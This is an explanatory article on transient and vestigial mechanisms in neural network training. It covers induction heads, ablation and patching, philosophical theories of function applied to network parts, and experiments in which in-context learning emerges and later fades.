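# Transient and vestigial mechanisms left over from earlier stages of neural network training

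## Mechanisms in trained networks and how they are followed through training

An artificial neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets through many small corrections. The trained network often contains organised internal parts that no engineer designed, such as a group of connections that copies repeated phrases or one that lowers the score of a name the text has already used twice. A part may exist because of something it did much earlier in training, when the rest of the network was different, although researchers usually explain the parts they find in a finished network by what those parts do now. Transient mechanisms form, affect the output for a time and then stop affecting it. Other mechanisms may leave vestigial parts, which persist although they no longer make the contribution that explains why they formed.

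### How training changes a network

Most of the networks discussed here are language models. A language model receives text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how likely that token is to come next. The training loss measures how far these predictions miss the text that actually followed. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step: the computer works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if the weight grew slightly, and then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, write the rule for a weight matrix W as

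W ← W − λ · E[∂L/∂W]

where L is the loss, λ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and E is an average over the data. In practice the average usually covers only a small random batch at each step, and the method is then stochastic gradient descent.

The update rule depends only on the loss at the current step. If slightly changing a weight would not affect the loss, its gradient is zero and the rule does not change it, whatever the weight did earlier. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, so a weight keeps its size only if the gradient continues to offset the shrinkage.

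A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment in training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints each: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run uses about 300 billion. Over most of the run, neighbouring checkpoints are therefore about two billion tokens apart, and they do not capture anything that appears and disappears between them.

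### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In an example from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the input is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and a good continuation is "sat". The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) compute outputs from the current vectors and add them to those vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as the channel through which all layers communicate. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position, here the second "cat", into logits for the next token.

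An MLP works on one position at a time. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another. At position i, a head gives a weight A_ij to each position j up to and including i, and these attention weights sum to one. In the usual shorthand, the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. It then adds to the residual stream at i the quantity

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the vector at position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head takes from there and what it writes at i. The attention weights come from a comparison. The head computes a query from the vector at i and a key from the vector at each j, and the better the two match, the larger the weight. If a head at the second "cat" puts most of its weight on "sat", information about "sat" arrives exactly where the model must produce the next word. With no heads at all, the model could predict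 only from the single token "cat".

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, count 144 heads and MLPs in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights and 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP.

### The induction circuit

A mechanism, or circuit, is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. One of the best-studied mechanisms in transformers completes repeated sequences, using attention heads in two different layers. Elhage and colleagues worked it out in transformers with two layers and no MLPs. On the cat sentence it runs like this:

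1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies the token it finds there. The vector at "sat" now records that the token here is "sat" and that the token before it was "cat".
2. In the later layer, an induction head computes its query at the second "cat" from the token "cat" itself. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "sat" represents "cat".
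3. The query and that key match, and the induction head attends to "sat".
4. The induction head copies "sat" towards the output, which raises the logit for "sat".

Because the keys are shifted by one position, a search for "cat" lands on the word that followed the earlier "cat".

The circuit needs two layers because, as Muşat and colleagues note, "sat" and the second "cat" share no information until a head moves it. Olsson and colleagues tested this requirement by changing the architecture. Their ordinary one-layer transformers never formed induction heads. When they let each head mix each position's key with the previous position's key, one-layer models also learned to use earlier text to improve their predictions, and deeper models did so earlier in training.

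Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads in large models by their behaviour, because nobody can yet trace the full computation in such models. They show the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that knowledge of ordinary phrases cannot help it. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. In a very small model, the circuit can be read directly from the weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers describe all the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer throughout idealised training. In their experiments, three of the 19, which together make up an induction head, grew large, and the loss fell as they grew.

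### Answers from the context and answers from the weights

The induction circuit is one way of doing in-context learning (ICL), which means answering from examples in the input without any change to the weights. The cat sentence doesn't fully isolate ICL, because cats sit often enough in ordinary text for a model to guess "sat" without it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) removed that ambiguity in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained small transformers on inputs of the form "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of characters, the digits stand for labels, and the right answer is 0. They drew the labels at random for every input, so learning a fixed label for each image would not help.

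In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations that training has stored in the weights. For example, a model uses IWL when it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", because the input doesn't mention Rome. A single network can use both IWL and in-context learning (ICL), and in some experiments it solves a task by ICL first and by IWL later.

### Testing what a part does

An attention head that attends to the right word may still have no influence on the answer. Researchers can test for influence by ablation, in which they set a component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs and measure how the predictions change. When Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small attention-only models, the models lost almost all of their in-context learning ability.

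A component whose removal has little effect may be redundant or a backup, and both possibilities have to be ruled out before it can be called a leftover. The second layer of Singh and colleagues' network had eight heads. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. But the strongest head reached 98 percent accuracy with the other seven switched off, and those seven reached about the same without it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails and then compensate for much of what was lost, about 70 percent in one result they cite.

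Ablation is also unselective. A part that helps complete "The Colosseum is in" might detect that the text is English, that the sentence concerns a location, or which landmark it names, and removing the part disrupts all of these together. Activation patching is more selective because it copies activations, the values a part produces on a given input, from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda save the model's activations on "The Louvre is in". They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one part's activations with the saved ones, and compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". The inputs differ only in the landmark, so a shift towards "Paris" means that the part carries information about the landmark.

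Patching from an altered input into a normal run shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour, while patching from the normal run into an altered one shows which parts are enough to restore it. For example, if either of two heads can produce the answer, corrupting one doesn't change the answer, but restoring one brings it back.

To test a whole circuit, Tigges and colleagues corrupted everything outside it and checked whether the behaviour remained. In one of their tasks, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

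Patching also has a limit that matters when comparing a network at different stages of training. Suppose patching one head moves the correct answer's lead by 0.5. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one place at a time generally cannot reveal whether the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head changed. Sometimes the effect stays nearly the same. In a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size in the median run. During training, however, all the heads can change at once.

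### Following a mechanism across checkpoints

The remedy is to repeat the tests at successive checkpoints, as the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra urged her field to do in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). This requires access to intermediate checkpoints, which companies rarely share, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). The work described here uses open models or models that the researchers trained themselves.

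Checkpoints most directly show when changes happen during training. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The gap was below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) early in training, rose abruptly to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, in dozens of models. That coincidence, which can't be seen from the final checkpoint alone, is good evidence of a connection. Structure can also form first. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which attention patterns that follow syntax appeared before accuracy on a grammar benchmark improved.

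Because timing alone shows only correlation, Singh and colleagues intervened during training by holding chosen activations at ideal values from the start, a technique they call clamping. When they supplied all but one piece of the induction circuit this way, the remaining piece developed smoothly. The loss again dropped abruptly when several pieces had to develop together.

A mechanism can change after it forms even if the score stays steady. Olsson and colleagues say their evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning is stronger for the moment of formation than for the end of training. Singh and colleagues found one such change by cutting the direct path from first-layer heads to the output while leaving the induction circuit intact. In the finished network, this lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, but at earlier checkpoints those heads had helped lower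 the loss directly. The layer had lost that direct role by the end of training, though three of its heads still served as previous-token heads.

Individual heads in larger models also gain and lose behaviours during training. In Pythia-160m, Tigges and colleagues found a head that began copying the correct name in the John-and-Mary sentence after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, another head stopped promoting successors (such as "Friday" after "Thursday") just as a different head began to do so more strongly. Task performance held up, as did their measures of each step in the John-and-Mary circuit, so they conclude that the algorithm stays stable while the heads that implement it change. They take this as encouraging for people who study finished models, although a head's final role may have been acquired late in training and so may not reflect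 its earlier history.

The components that make up circuits can also change at a larger scale. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked OLMo-2-1B, another open model, over a run of about 4 trillion tokens. In the first 32 billion tokens, a measure of how consistently a task uses the same components ranged from 44 to 67 percent across tasks. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens.

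Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a part of the computation whose effect changes sign. They tested Pythia models on sentences of the John-and-Mary type and saw that early in training the models come to prefer the wrong name, the one that occurs twice. In the 160-million-weight model, accuracy in a choice between the two names falls to 0.317 at step 2,000, well below chance, and later rises almost to the maximum. The loss on ordinary text keeps falling throughout that window, so the overall training curve gives no hint of the episode. They then patched the activations at the second mention of the repeated name and measured the correct name's lead over the repeated one, in logits:

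| | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Model left intact | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| Second mention patched | +0.200 | −0.333 |

The same intervention at the same position helps the early model and ruins the finished one. Using random values instead of the patch gave nearly identical results, which indicates that the effect comes mostly from destroying what was there. At the early checkpoint, a set of heads copies the repeated name into the prediction, and the head that suppresses that name in the finished model gives less than one percent of its attention to the repeated mention. In models of three sizes, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the corresponding head's final weights into the early checkpoint and recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. The remainder depends on changes elsewhere in the network.

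## What makes a part of a network vestigial

Cave-dwelling animals from many unrelated groups have small, simplified eyes that see poorly or not at all. Biologists call these eyes vestigial, which implies that they do little for the animal now and that it has them because eyes helped its ancestors. Likewise, a vestigial part of a network would be one that exists because it contributed earlier in training but no longer does. Making this definition exact requires saying what it means for a part to have a function, and philosophers of biology use "function" in two senses.

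### Function as contribution and function as history

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that the function of a part is its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. A researcher picks a capacity, breaks it into simpler ones and assigns these to parts. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, gives the example of feeding. It breaks down into taking in, chewing and digesting food and absorbing the nutrients, and the analysis continues until it reaches something as simple as a membrane that lets a substance through. Amundson and Lauder (1994) quote Cummins's formula in *Function Without Purpose*. Paraphrased, X functions as an F in a system, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, if X can do F there and the analysis adequately explains the capacity partly by citing X's ability to do F.

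Ablation and activation patching test for functions of this kind. In the induction circuit, G is the capacity to continue repeated text, F is copying the word that followed the earlier occurrence, and the analysis is the four-step account of the circuit.

The formula doesn't refer to history, and any capacity can be the starting point. A human body has the capacity to die of liver flukes, and relative to that capacity the liver has the function of housing them. Griffiths also describes a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe, which functions as a one-way valve if it lets water through in only one direction. Cummins conceded that many such analyses are trivial. He thought an analysis was valuable when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind, and when the system's organisation is complex.

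A valve in a vein is there because its effect on the flow helped earlier animals to survive and reproduce. The dirt in the pipe has the same effect, but that doesn't explain why the dirt is there. Larry Wright built this difference into his 1973 definition, on which the function of X is F if X is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of X's being there. On Ruth Millikan's account, very roughly, an item has the function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and it exists because they did. Karen Neander used natural selection to define a part's function as whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors and led selection to favour the genes behind it. Philosophers call this the selected-effects sense of function. Unlike Cummins's sense, it provides a standard for malfunction. A malformed heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping,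 so it counts as malfunctioning.

Either sense can apply to a trait without the other. Griffiths points out in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation* that a trait built by selection must once have helped its bearers but may no longer do so, and that a trait that helps now may have no history of selection.

### Griffiths's account of vestiges

A definition of function that accepts selection from any period would wrongly credit the human appendix with a function it lost long ago. Distant ancestors presumably benefited from the appendix, and that benefit is part of the reason people have one.

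Griffiths adds a time limit. F is a proper function of a trait i in systems of type S if and only if a "proximal selective explanation" of why some S's still have i must cite F as a component of the fitness that i confers. An explanation is proximal if selection acted during the last evolutionarily significant period, or would have acted if mutations had not been unusually scarce. This period must be long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, the trait would regress significantly if it contributed nothing to fitness.

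A trait becomes vestigial relative to a past function F when a whole period of that length has passed in which doing F did not increase its bearers' fitness. It is vestigial outright, or "simpliciter", if this holds for all its past functions. Requiring such a long period prevents a trait from losing and regaining its function with every temporary change in the environment.

Because the definition is relative to a particular function, a vestige can still be useful for something else. In an example Griffiths takes from Darwin, certain primates bared their teeth in preparation for attack, and the expression later acquired the function of showing anger. In humans it only shows anger, so it is vestigial relative to preparing for attack but functional relative to communication. A vestige also need not have shrunk, because its new use may preserve it or the mutations that would have reduced it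 may not have occurred. Griffiths extends the account to artefacts, such as features of stone buildings that derive from construction in wood.

*Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) describes two problems with Griffiths's time limit. Selection needs heritable variation, and a useful trait may have varied too little recently for selection to act on it. Selection may also have preserved a trait for an effect other than its apparent function. If birds with feathers worse for flying die of cold before they ever fly, selection has kept the better feathers for their warmth, even though the survivors use them to fly. For F to be a trait's function, Schwartz therefore requires that selection favoured the trait for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and that the trait has recently helped its bearers by doing F.

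### A definition for networks

In a network, a part such as an attention head corresponds to the trait, earlier checkpoints to the ancestors, and lower training loss to fitness. The evolutionarily significant period is harder to translate. If an unused part has zero gradient and the training run has no weight decay, the update rule leaves the part unchanged. The part would then never regress, however long training continued, so by Griffiths's rule it could never become a vestige. Schwartz's separate conditions avoid this problem, provided the researcher states how long the part has contributed nothing.

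A part P is vestigial relative to a function F, for a stated set of inputs and a stated stretch of training that ends at the checkpoint under study, if it meets four conditions:

1. P persists: its weights still have recognisable structure from the time when it did F.
2. P once lowered the training loss by doing F.
3. That contribution explains why training produced P or kept it.
4. Throughout the stated stretch, P has not improved performance on the stated inputs by doing F, and it does not do so even when researchers disable the parts that now do F.

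The first condition is that the part must still be the same part that existed earlier in training. Amundson and Lauder argue against the view that only function makes something a heart, pointing out that anatomists can recognise a heart too malformed to pump by its tissue, its connections and its origin in the embryo. An attention head has a fixed position in the network, so it is easy to find at every checkpoint. But training can overwrite the matrices at that position, and then the old part is gone even though the head still has the same number.

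Condition 3 is stricter than condition 2, because a part may have done F without having formed because of F. In one of Amundson and Lauder's examples, selection for running endurance in lizards could also change heart mass, body size and the number of eggs laid. A gradient step likewise changes many weights at once. Amundson and Lauder think it is virtually impossible to identify past selection on a particular structure. Researchers who study training are better placed, since they can save checkpoints and rerun training with F blocked to see whether P still forms.

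The last clause of condition 4 is an addition to Griffiths's account. Without it, two heads that can each do the whole job would both look vestigial, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

### Whether gradient descent counts as selection

Neander's definition refers to ancestors and genes, and Griffiths's refers to the proportion of systems that have a trait. Ordinary training adjusts a single network whose parts do not reproduce, so it may be unable to give a part a selected function at all.

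*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which a weight configuration gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes a broader idea from theories of mental representation, that internal states acquire functions through selection or learning. Griffiths's account of artefacts also supports this view, because he counts it as selection when a designer compares imagined alternatives and builds the best one. A gradient calculation similarly compares the current network with slightly different ones that nobody builds, although no designer considers them.

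The philosopher Justin Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017) presents a version of the selected-effects theory that doesn't require reproduction. It defines a thing's function as the activity that helped it, or things of its kind, to reproduce or to last better than others in the same population. This covers learning by trial and error. If a caged animal tries several movements and keeps the one that opens the door, that movement acquires the function of opening the door, even though movements have no offspring. Garson requires the members of a population to affect one another's chances of lasting. Rocks scattered on a beach don't affect one another in this way, so their hardness doesn't have the function of preserving them, even though hard rocks outlast soft ones.

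The heads in a layer come fairly close to meeting this requirement. Suppose two heads could each supply "sat" after the second "cat". As one learns to do so, the remaining error shrinks, and so does the gradient that would have strengthened the other. Weight decay then weakens the other head. But most steps of gradient descent reshape heads, and selection between finished heads is at most a small part of the process. It is much less clear that Garson's theory covers a head that improves gradually without competing against another.

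In *Learning and selection*, Kingsbury (2008) challenges the whole approach, arguing that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not, and that an appeal to learning as selection cannot justify giving beliefs proper functions. Gradient descent looks like a poor candidate for a selection process, because the computer calculates a direction and moves the weights that way, without trying variants and keeping the successful ones.

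That contrast is less sharp than it appears. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a procedure that never calculates a gradient. It adds a small random number with variance σ² to every weight, measures the resulting change in loss ΔL, and accepts the mutation with probability

min(1, e^(−β·ΔL))

where β sets how strictly the procedure rejects changes for the worse. They proved that, for very small mutations and averaged over many runs, the weights follow the path of gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2. With σ = 0.01 and β = 200, for example, the rate is 0.01. The procedure needs only one copy of the network. So blind trial and error, which many would call selection, can lead to the same place by the same average route. It doesn't follow that the two procedures are of the same kind, and a critic can still say that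 one network and its latest mutant do not make a population.

The four conditions don't depend on how this dispute ends. They require only that the part is there because of what it did, which is Wright's formula, and Wright meant it to cover deliberate choice as well as natural selection. Gradient descent literally satisfies the formula, since it strengthens a connection when doing so would lower the loss. Someone who denies that training is selection can accept "selected function" as a name for that past contribution without accepting the standard that comes with functions in biology, by which a copying head that stops copying has malfunctioned.

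### Parts that resemble vestiges

A by-product never made a contribution of its own. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) takes its example from St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Wherever two of the arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Any dome on such arches has spandrels, but artists decorated the four at St Mark's so well that a visitor might suppose the spaces were made for the mosaics. The short forelimbs of *Tyrannosaurus* have a different history, because they derive from longer working limbs in its ancestors. Gould and Lewontin accept that the animal used them for something, but object to treating that use as the reason the limbs became small. The reduction may have been a side effect of growth in the head and hindlimbs.

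A reused part, as the term is used here, formed within one mechanism and now works within another. This is narrower than exaptation, a term Gould and Vrba (1982) coined in *Exaptation* for features that help an organism now although selection did not build them for their current role. Their example, from Darwin, is the unfused seams in a young mammal's skull, which ease its passage at birth. Young birds and reptiles have the same seams and need only break out of an egg, so the seams cannot have arisen to ease birth. Exaptation also covers by-products that become useful.

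Such a part may or may not be vestigial relative to its old function. Tooth-baring is vestigial in this sense because humans no longer bare their teeth to prepare a bite. In the account Gould and Vrba discuss, feathers began as insulation and later served for flight. They still keep birds warm, so they are not vestigial relative to insulation.

Backup parts are the hardest to distinguish from vestigial ones. Suppose a head once copied names and another head took over, but the old head can still copy names when researchers disable the new one. Although the old head is left over from earlier training, under condition 4 it counts as a backup as long as it keeps that ability.

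A part that works only on rare inputs can look idle in any ordinary test, but it differs from a part with an ability that no input ever triggers. Some anatomists study unused abilities too. Amundson and Lauder mention a proposal to test a muscle at 40 percent of its resting length even when it never contracts by more than 10 percent in the animal's life. In a network, an unused ability adds nothing to performance until the inputs change.

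Finally, a part that formed early in training is not vestigial if it still does its original job. An example is a previous-token head that continues to feed the induction circuit.

In the table, a "yes" to the question points to the kind of part named beside it.

| Kind of part | Diagnostic question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Vestigial part | Did it once help by doing F, and has that help ended even when the parts that now do F are disabled? | Ablations at early and late checkpoints, singly and in groups |
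| By-product | Has it lacked any contribution of its own at every stage since it appeared? | Ablations throughout training |
| Reused part | Did it form within one mechanism, and does it now work within another? | Circuit analyses from both periods |
| Backup part | Does it start doing F when the part that normally does F is disabled? | Ablation of the main part, then of both |
| Part active on rare inputs | Does removing it raise the loss on a small, identifiable group of inputs? | Inputs that activate the part most strongly |
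| Early part still in use | Does it still make the contribution that led training to build it? | The same ablation at early and late checkpoints |

### Three invented heads

Suppose that the output matrix W_O of a head in a finished network contains only zeros, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream on any input. This alone does not make it vestigial. If the head never did anything, it fails condition 2. But suppose that earlier checkpoints show it copying "sat" after the second "cat", that blocking this contribution in a rerun prevents the head from forming, and that its query and key matrices still direct it to the right word. The head would then be vestigial relative to copying, because half of its mechanism remains. If training has scrambled those matrices as well, nothing of the old part persists and the head fails condition 1.

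A second head raises the logit for "sat" by 2, and an MLP in a later layer lowers it by 2 on exactly the same inputs. Ablating the head alone leaves the MLP's −2 in place, so the predictions get worse and the head appears to be useful. Ablating both changes nothing. This pair could have arisen if the head improved predictions early in training, a better source of the answer then developed, and the gradient built a correction in the MLP before it had removed the head. The head would then be vestigial relative to promoting "sat", even though it is active and removing it does damage. Under Cummins's formula, the head's present function could be to offset the MLP, much as the dirt could be a valve, but that is not why training built the head. If the MLP cancels the head on only some inputs, the head may still serve its original function on the others.

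The third head helps on one token in a million, where it lowers the loss by 5 nats. Its benefit averaged over all text is 0.000005 nats, and a test on 10,000 tokens has only about a 1 percent chance of including a token where it helps. At the 2.1 million tokens per step of the Pythia runs, however, an average training step would include about two such tokens, so the gradient would continue to reflect the head's contribution. The head therefore has a present function on the training data, and a researcher who called it vestigial would have tested too few inputs. If the developers removed all such cases from the data halfway through training, the head would become vestigial for the remaining inputs once the stated stretch had passed. It would still have a function on any set that included the old cases, for as long as its weights lasted.

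## In-context learning that appears and then fades

Individual heads in Pythia-160m gained and lost their behaviours while the model's performance did not decline. In some small transformers, the network as a whole first answers from examples in its input and later stops doing so, although the training loss continues to fall.

### The data that make in-context learning emerge

Language models acquire in-context learning (ICL) although nobody designs their training to produce it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated why by training transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each character is a class with a numerical label. An input has eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing, the query, whose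 label the network must give.

The labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could have memorized them. Whether it learned to use the context instead depended on the data. Chan and colleagues trained networks on a mix of "bursty" and random inputs. In a bursty input, the query's character appears three times among the eight examples. A larger share of bursty inputs led to more ICL and less in-weights learning (IWL). So did raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, or using varied drawings of each character instead of a single one. Ordinary text is also bursty, since a rare surname that appears once in an article will probably appear again a few lines later. Architecture also mattered, as recurrent networks of the same size never rose above chance on ICL.

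In most of these experiments a network ended up with ICL or IWL but not both. The exception came from data in which some classes are much more common than others. In a Zipf distribution, the probability of the class with frequency rank x is

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

where a larger exponent α means a more uneven distribution. At α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the networks kept a high level of ICL and also memorized the ten most common classes.

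Chan and colleagues noticed that some networks began with in-context learning and moved towards in-weights learning. They saw no such change with the burstiest data, but they stopped training at about 500,000 steps.

### Training for a hundred times longer

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for up to 50 million steps in settings that strongly favour ICL. Their standard network had 12 layers with eight heads each and represented every item as a vector of 64 numbers. The data contained 1,600 Omniglot classes with 20 drawings each, and a small image-processing network, trained together with the transformer, turned the drawings into vectors. Every training input was bursty, with a context that held three examples of the query's class, three of a second class, and one each of two others. Repeating the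 second class as often as the query's class prevented the network from succeeding just by choosing the most frequent label.

In the made-up inputs below, each letter stands for a character, and a repeated letter stands for another drawing of the same character. During training, K is always labeled 7 and M is labeled 12.

| Type of input | Examples in the context | Query | Answer by ICL | Answer by IWL |
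|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | K 7, M 12, R 3, K 7, K 7, M 12, S 9, M 12 | K | 7 | 7 |
| ICL test | M 0, K 1, K 1, M 0, K 1, M 0, M 0, K 1 | K | 1 | 7 |
| IWL test | M 12, R 3, T 20, S 9, U 31, V 5, W 44, Z 18 | K | none | 7 |

On the training input, the network can find an earlier K and copy the label after it, as an induction head would, or it can recall that K's label is 7. Both give the right answer, so training accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses.

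The ICL test assigns the labels 0 and 1 at random for each input, so what the network has memorized about K doesn't help. The researchers compare only the scores for 0 and 1, so chance accuracy is 50 percent. In the IWL test, the context contains neither K nor the label 7, so the network must rely on a stored association to produce the label, and chance accuracy is 1 in 1,600.

A network could not have memorized whole inputs. Singh and colleagues estimate that more than 10^27 are possible, and 50 million training steps of 32 inputs each cover only 1.6 billion. The network could have memorized associations between single drawings and their labels, though, because each of the 32,000 drawings serves as the query about 50,000 times in a run of that length.

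Accuracy on the ICL test peaked some time after 500,000 steps, where the earlier experiments had ended. It then declined slowly while accuracy on the IWL test climbed. The training loss fell throughout and the network labelled the training inputs with 100 percent accuracy, so neither measure showed the change.

The fading that Chan and colleagues had seen was less surprising because some of their training inputs contained no example of the query's class. ICL could not solve those inputs, and memorization lowered the loss. In the new experiment, every context contained an example of the query's class, and ICL still faded even though it could solve the whole task.

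In-weights learning (IWL) accuracy rose slowly, partly because the right label is always in the context during training but not during the test. In additional runs, Singh and colleagues put the right label in the test context, next to the wrong character, and accuracy improved. The improvement is an early sign of context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which a network uses stored associations to choose among the labels in the context.

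The same runs included a stricter ICL test that swaps two familiar labels, so that K appears with 12 and M with 7. For K, a network that follows the context answers 12, and one that relies on memory answers 7. With 1,600 classes, accuracy on this test never reached 50 percent. With 12,800 classes, which the researchers obtained by rotating and flipping the drawings, it rose above 50 percent and then fell before accuracy on the ordinary ICL test had declined. When ICL appears to fade therefore depends on how strongly the context in the test conflicts with memory.

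### What delays the decline

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data, and ICL faded in nearly every setting where it had emerged.

| Change | Peak of ICL accuracy | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent trend; lower with 18 layers than with 12 | About as steep |
| Longer vectors | Higher | More gradual |
| More drawings per class (10, 15, 20) | Higher | Steeper |
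| More classes (1,600 to 12,800) | Higher | More gradual |
| Zipf exponent 1 instead of 0 | Much later | Gradual |
| Zipf exponent 2 | ICL does not emerge | None to observe |

The number of classes matters more than the amount of data. Two runs used 256,000 drawings each, one with 12,800 classes of 20 and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly in the run with more classes, perhaps because each class came up less often and took longer to memorize.

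The Zipf results fit this explanation. With 1,600 classes, each class makes up about 0.06 percent of the data at exponent 0, while the most common class makes up 13 percent at exponent 1 and 61 percent at exponent 2. At exponent 2, a network can therefore get most answers right by memorizing a few labels, and it never developed ICL. At exponent 1, most classes are still rare, and ICL peaked much later. A researcher who stopped training such a network early would find both ICL and IWL and might think the combination was permanent.

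To move closer to language, the researchers replaced the drawings with token embeddings, the vectors that a language model's first layer receives as input. They took the embeddings from four sizes of LLaMA, a family of open language models, and grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five. One class, for example, contained "Britain", "England" and "Madrid". They made two groupings for each model size, which gave eight datasets. ICL did not emerge from some random starting weights, but whenever it did, it faded, and sooner than with the drawings. This extends the result to the vocabulary of language models but not to language, because the inputs were still lists of labelled items.

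Only L2 regularization stopped the decline. It adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pushes every weight towards zero, much like weight decay. As the penalty grew, ICL declined more slowly and then didn't decline at all during the runs, while IWL faded instead. With a penalty coefficient above 0.0001, ICL became transient again and IWL never developed. But regularization doesn't always protect ICL. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) describes a one-layer model that loses ICL because of regularization, which suggests a different cause for the decline.

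### The same pattern in other tasks

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in a model that predicts sequences of states, so the pattern doesn't depend on Omniglot or on this architecture. Some of the model's neurons encode particular transitions between states in the later phase but not the earlier one, as one would expect if memorization had taken over.

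*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) reproduced the effect in a much simpler network, with a single attention head followed by an MLP. Each input contains 30 labelled points on a sphere and one unlabelled point. A labelling rule consists of five hidden reference points, and every point takes the label of the nearest one. The researchers trained the network on only m different rules, so that memorization was possible, and tested it on new ones.

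With m = 2 rules, the network seemed to memorize at once and performed poorly on new rules. With 4, 8 or 16, it learned to handle new rules and then gradually lost that ability. With 512 or 2,048, the ability lasted longer, which agrees with the effect of adding classes in the Omniglot experiments. In the run with 16 rules, accuracy on the familiar rules kept improving as accuracy on new rules fell. The network must still have used the examples in its context to tell which familiar rule applied, because the same point takes different labels under different rules.

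### Unfamiliar words in language models

In all these experiments, researchers designed the data so that memorization could eventually replace ICL. Predicting natural text, by contrast, often requires the context, as with a name invented for a story. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, therefore studied models trained on ordinary text. They distinguish conditional ICL, which may draw on what the model knows about the words, from structural ICL, which works even if a word's embedding contains no information. An English speaker who reads "The blick is dax" can tell from the words' positions alone that "blick" is a noun and "dax" an adjective.

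Anand and colleagues first tested the MultiBERTs, language models trained to fill in hidden words, whose developers released intermediate checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to separate nouns from adjectives in real sentences. They then applied it to sentences of the form "The dog is happy", with random vectors in place of the noun and adjective. The probe's accuracy on these sentences rose sharply early in the model's training and fell to chance by the end. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", probes from later checkpoints increasingly classified words by identity rather than position.

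This is weaker evidence than a wrong answer from the model itself, because the researchers fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, using familiar words. Once those words' own vectors encode their part of speech, a probe can classify them without using the context, so the signal from the context may still be present.

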